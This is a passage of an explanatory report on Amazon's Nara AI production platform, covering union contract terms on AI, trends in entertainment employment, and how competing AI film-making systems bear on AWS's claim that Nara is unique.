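| SAG-AFTRA (actors), film and television | 30 June 2030 | Get consent for most uses of an actor's digital double; bargain before giving a human role to an invented AI performer | Use the invented performer if it adds enough value |
| SAG-AFTRA, television animation | 30 June 2026 | Bargain over any AI-generated voice; get consent before using a performer's name in a prompt | Alter a voice into another language, if it pays residuals |
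| Writers Guild | 1 May 2030 | Tell writers if material they receive came from AI; not force them to use AI | Offer the tools to writers who want them |
| Animation Guild | 31 July 2027 | Give artists written notice before requiring generative AI, and consult those who ask | Require them to use Nara |

SAG-AFTRA members approved the new film and television contract by more than 91 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a particular actor, from a "synthetic", which looks like a real person but not anyone in particular. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that studios can now make a replica from footage they have already shot, without scanning the actor. Such a replica has the same protections as one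 made from a scan. The rule would matter if Amazon fine-tuned a model on an actor's scenes to generate new ones.

A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role has to show that it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor, but the contract doesn't define the phrase. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator may award more than the actor would have earned. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for an automatic payment equal to an actor's wages, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, but studios wouldn't consider it.

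Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That delay would be a nuisance on a year-long production, but it could use up most of a schedule like that of Nara's pilots, which took five or eight weeks. The delay becomes a stronger deterrent as Nara gets faster.

For the first Nara series, the animation contract is more relevant. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) says that producers must notify the union and bargain over any synthetic voice, "not just a human character", so the rule would cover characters such as a cupcake or a hen. No successor to that contract has been found, but under American labour law most terms of an expired contract remain in force while the sides negotiate.

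Writers have kept the protections they won in 2023. These include the studios' promises to disclose AI material and not to force writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. Directors negotiated new terms, including more authority over AI-generated footage and an employer-funded training programme, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

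Under new rules on training data, studios must notify the actors' and writers' unions when they license work to another company to train a commercial AI system that the public can use. Amazon trains Nara's in-house models itself and keeps them private. Going by published descriptions of the rules, Amazon could therefore train these models on every film and script it owns without notifying either union.

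Animators got the weakest terms. Alexa reports that they can neither refuse to use generative AI nor stop studios from training models on their work. The main agreement runs until July 2027, according to The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages*. Under the Disney contract, for example, an artist can ask for a consultation and suggest alternatives to an AI tool, but only if the production schedule allows it. The studio must defend artists against legal claims over the AI tools they use at work if they followed its policies. The studio may test an AI system on a real production without triggering the rules on technological change. If a dispute goes to arbitration, the arbitrator may not forbid or restrict the system.

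Disney may not require artists to hand over their prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee", and a clause like this could cause problems for a platform like Nara. Nara is supposed to make each production faster than the last, and reusing saved prompts is an obvious way to do that. If an animator's prompts from one season allowed the studio to hire fewer animators for the next, a union with the same clause could argue that the studio had broken it. The union would find the link hard to prove unless the provenance records showed whose prompts the studio had reused.

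None of these terms would stop a studio from replacing a crew of 300 with a crew of 100. The AI rules mainly protect people who have already been hired, and the Animation Guild's agreement sets no minimum number of animators. The agreement does require three writers on an animated series, but a studio can avoid that by hiring one writer or one team to write the whole show.

### What the employment figures can show

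The best-known study of AI and jobs in this field is *Future Unscripted*, which the Animation Guild and three other groups commissioned. Screen Daily dates it to January 2024. It drew on a survey of 300 entertainment executives, so it is evidence of what managers were planning before video models became good enough for most professional work. It doesn't measure how many animators later lost their jobs.

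Entertainment employment in Los Angeles has fallen sharply. The Ankler, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that the county lost 41,000 film and television jobs in three years, a quarter of its entertainment workforce. The Miami Herald reports that entertainment jobs have fallen 30 per cent since their 2022 peak.

AI is unlikely to have caused most of this. The decline began in 2022, and the first season of *House of David*, one of the first major productions to use generative AI, did not appear until 2025. In between, there were strikes in 2023, streaming services cut spending, and many productions moved abroad. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar jobs at studios that adopted it early and late, or compare jobs that AI affects differently, such as those of storyboard artists and set carpenters.

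The bureau's payroll figures would be a fair test of Cheng's prediction because they count jobs held during one pay period each month, not hirings. In the example, average employment over 40 weeks would fall from 300 to 125 even though the number of hirings rose.

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and February 2026, including some at Prime Video, and gave its success with AI as one of the reasons, according to The Independent. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors in October that the first round of cuts had more to do with the company's culture than with AI. The jobs were in offices rather than on film crews, and Amazon cut them before Nara's beta was due to open.

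## Is it the only system of its kind, as AWS says?

Several other companies are pursuing the same savings as Amazon, and some of them already offer film-makers much of what Nara is supposed to do. Yet when Amazon presented the platform in May, Samira Bakhtiar of AWS said the company had assembled "the only end-to-end AI content creation ecosystem in the industry", TheWrap reported. She was referring to Amazon as a whole, and listed its infrastructure, creative tools, distribution and funding.

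That list leaves out AI models, unless Bakhtiar counted them as creative tools. The models are the part Amazon depends on others for most. Nara calls outside video models, and Amazon has stopped developing most of its own Nova family. It had already closed a research group called the AGI Lab, according to Constantin.

"End-to-end" could mean that one company owns every stage, from the computers to the streaming service, or that a producer can get everything through one company and its partners. Bakhtiar probably meant the looser sense, since the same statement also mentioned Luma, fal and Innovative Dreams. But if Amazon's partners count, its rivals' partners have to count too, which makes "only" hard to defend.

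### Netflix and InterPositive

In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a 16-person company that the actor and director Ben Affleck had founded in 2022 and kept secret for four years. Netflix paid $587 million, according to mxdwn Movies' *Netflix Pays $587 Million To Purchase Ben Affleck's AI Firm InterPositive* (2026).

InterPositive works on a production's own dailies rather than generating clips from written prompts. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck explains that the team filmed its own training footage on a soundstage to teach the model how shots fit together and how to handle problems such as bad lighting. The tool can relight a scene, replace a background, remove the rigging from a stunt or supply a shot that the crew missed, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026). If rain interrupts a scene at dusk and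 the crew has to finish it at noon the next day, InterPositive should be able to make the noon shots look like dusk.

This problem is easier than Amazon's. A camera recorded the actor's face, so it is already the same in every shot and the model only has to preserve it. A tool like this would be of little use for a cartoon, but Netflix has also set up INKubator, an internal animation studio built around AI.

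About 300 Netflix titles have used generative AI, compared with a single experimental one the year before, according to 钟 (2026), in *Netflix 斥资 5.87 亿美元收购本·阿弗莱克 AI 影视公司，约 300 部作品已采用生成式 AI*. One altered background may be enough for a title to count, and many of the 300 were probably under way before Netflix owned InterPositive. The documentary *The American Experiment* has about 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that this footage took about half the usual time and cost about half as much. That matches the more modest of Cheng's two forecasts, but only for 17 minutes of footage rather than a whole show.

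Affleck said his own film *Animals*, which Netflix released on 9 October, used AI "for lots of things", according to The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026). He wouldn't say which, because he didn't want to spoil the illusion. He very likely used InterPositive's tools.

Netflix has models, tools, money and one of the world's largest streaming services, but it has no cloud business and has long rented its computing from AWS.

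### A virtual stage for hire

Innovative Dreams, which Jon Erwin runs, is harder to classify because AWS is one of its backers. Erwin's studio, Wonder Project, launched it with Luma in April. Luma (2026) describes it as a production services company with a virtual stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. Luma supplies AI models and agents, and AWS supplies the computing.

Artists can spend months preparing the scenery for an ordinary LED stage. At Innovative Dreams, a director can switch to a later time of day or add a few people to the background during the shoot. The company also records actors' movements, which artists can transfer to digital figures, and finishes the effects afterwards. Erwin says some digital assets now take three or four days instead of about ten weeks (Hoodline, *Jon Erwin Says AI Can Save Hollywood Jobs in L.A*, 2026).

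Unlike Nara, this service is meant for other studios as well. In the launch announcement, the company promised to work with outside film-makers "in the coming months", but its only known release is still *The Old Stories: Moses*, which Wonder Project made in partnership with Amazon MGM Studios. The first two episodes came out in May on Wonder Project's subscription channel on Prime Video.

AWS is also an investor in Luma, so Innovative Dreams is better evidence for Amazon's "ecosystem" than against it. AWS is therefore helping to sell other studios some of the abilities that Amazon MGM Studios keeps to itself in Nara. A competitor of Prime Video could hire the stage, though it would probably want a contract that restricts who can see the footage.

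### Google, from the cloud to YouTube

Google is the strongest counterexample among American companies. It has a cloud business, develops its own video models, and owns YouTube. Its film-making tool, Flow, is open to anyone with a paid Google AI subscription. In May, Google added a new model, Gemini Omni Flash, which accepts text, pictures, sound and video. It also added an agent that helps plan and edit projects, and let users build their own workflows by describing them, according to *Google adds AI agents and mobile apps to creative Flow tools* (Tarre, 2026).

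An August update dealt with some of the errors that Amazon says Nara fixes. iPhone in Canada's *Gemini Omni Can Now Direct AI Video and Finish in 4K* (2026) explains that the model can now use the previous ten seconds of a clip when continuing it, instead of just the last one. Ten seconds of the hen running show the rhythm of her steps much better than one second does. Users can also supply the first and last frames and let the model create the movement between them.

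A clip can now be up to 40 seconds long. A ten-minute episode would need at least 15 such clips, with 14 joins between them, compared with 39 joins if the clips were 15 seconds long. Rough drafts cost a third as much as clips at the standard resolution, so a director could draft ten versions of a shot for little more than the price of three standard clips.

Google (2026) promotes the finished clips as ready for broadcast editing but mentions no connection to Maya or Nuke and no way to carry over data from a film set. Based on the published descriptions, Nara is better suited to a large production. Other companies fill some of the gap. Adobe offers Google's model in its AI service, Firefly, and Runway uses it too. A studio's engineers can also connect the model to their own software.

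Google had done less on funding until 22 June, when it announced a research partnership with A24, the studio behind *Backrooms*. Google invested about $75 million in A24, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24*. The money bought a share in the studio, whereas Amazon's fund is for AI series. The agreement lasts several years, lets A24 use other companies' tools and gives Google no access to A24's films. One of the first projects is a tool for making storyboards. Scott Belsky, who leads A24's technology division, says AI developers are wrong to promise cheaper and faster films and should promise better ones.

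Google had already supported at least one film. Connie He joined the company to make *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, which was due to premiere at the Tribeca Festival in June. She told TheWrap that using AI had probably made the short more expensive than ordinary animation would have been.

### India, China and a customer of AWS

Jiostar has a studio's money and its own streaming service, and it released its AI-generated *Mahabharat* months before Amazon announced Nara. Jiostar's head of generative AI, Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, said that China already has a generative AI anime industry worth $20 billion.

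The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent cast serious doubt on AWS's claim that Nara is the only system of its kind. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, the Wan video models, a film company and the streaming service Youku. Tencent owns a cloud business, the Hunyuan video models and Tencent Video, and it finances films and series. They may not have production platforms as unified as Nara is meant to be, but both own more of the important models than Amazon does.

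AWS itself has published a case study of another such "ecosystem". Its customer Anamana, a Singapore company founded in 2025, makes very short animated serials. According to AWS, Anamana combines a studio that uses AI agents with systems that distribute the episodes and recommend them to viewers. Anamana is tiny next to Amazon and rents its cloud computing from AWS, but it handles both making a series and showing it.

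| Company | What its system does | What it lacks or gets from others | Who can use it | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nara) | Shared workspace for animation and live action | Some of the video models | Amazon MGM Studios and creators it selects | Pilots for three animated series; unnamed live-action productions |
| Netflix (InterPositive) | Repairs and alters filmed footage | Cloud, from AWS | Netflix's creative partners | Probably *Animals* |
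| Innovative Dreams | Films actors against AI scenery and finishes the effects | Models from Luma, cloud from AWS; no streaming service | Studios that hire it | *The Old Stories: Moses* |
| Google (Flow and its video models) | Generates, extends and edits clips | No regular commissioning of series | Subscribers, developers, users of Adobe Firefly and Runway | *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, with custom models |
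| Jiostar | Produces and streams AI-generated series | Unclear | No known outside users | *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh* |

Neither Amazon nor Netflix is known to have publicly named a finished title made with its system. The most prominent AI series on Prime Video, *Castle Walls*, came from an outside producer.

### A platform that belongs to the buyer

Who controls the tools matters much more to a production than whether that company owns a cloud. Nara's owner also buys series, while Flow's owner mostly doesn't, and any studio can pay to use Flow. InterPositive is as closed as Nara, since Netflix has no plans to sell it, but a production could probably stop using it more easily. It works on footage the crew has already shot, which a producer who lost access could give to an ordinary effects company. A series whose designs, notes and half-finished shots are all in Nara would have more to move.

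The owner of the platform may also keep most of the savings. Streaming services often pay a producer the cost of a series plus a percentage. Suppose a season costs $10 million and the service adds 20 per cent, so the producer earns $2 million. If AI halves the cost and the terms stay the same, the service pays $6 million instead of $12 million, and the producer's fee falls to $1 million.

With licensed tools, the producer could make the season for the same $5 million and offer it to several services at a fixed price of $8 million. The buyer would still save $4 million, and the producer would earn $3 million. But if the models kept changing the hen's beak and the repairs raised the cost to $9 million, the producer would bear the $1 million loss.

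Amazon hasn't disclosed how it pays for the Nara series, so it may have offered better terms than these. It would still have an advantage in negotiating a second season, because Nara tracks a production's progress. Amazon could presumably see how many attempts each shot took and how long the artists spent on it. A producer using Flow or Firefly can keep that information from a buyer.

Licensed tools also have drawbacks. Someone has to connect them, keep track of versions and pay for them before there is a buyer. The supplier can raise its prices or replace a model halfway through a season. Nara should spare its users much of this work, and unlike a Google subscription, it puts them in direct contact with a company that orders series. For an animator without savings, that could easily be worth more than the freedom to sell elsewhere. An established producer with several interested buyers has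 better reasons to license the tools.

### How much of the claim holds

Amazon has what Bakhtiar listed: AWS, Prime Video, the GenAI Creators' Fund and Nara. Nobody outside the company knows how large the fund is, and some of Nara's connections to other software were probably unfinished as late as September. The "end-to-end" claim is fair if it means that Amazon and its partners can supply everything a production needs, but not if it means that Amazon owns all of it, because some of the models are from outside the company.

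AWS's claim that Nara is the only system of its kind in the industry was already doubtful in May because of Alibaba and Tencent, unless "the industry" meant Hollywood. Even in Hollywood, the claim depended on treating Google's support for films as too small to count and excluding Netflix because it doesn't own its cloud. Google's investment in A24 a month later made its support harder to dismiss. Renting a cloud was never a very good reason to exclude Netflix, because a director gets the same pictures from a rented computer.

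By December 2026 Amazon's position on models had also weakened. It was winding down Nova Reel while Google was improving a video model that other companies could use. Amazon is still unusual among American companies because it sells cloud computing, commissions and streams series, and has built a platform for producing them. That is a narrower claim than the one AWS made, and it describes Amazon's business more than any advantage for the people making a series.
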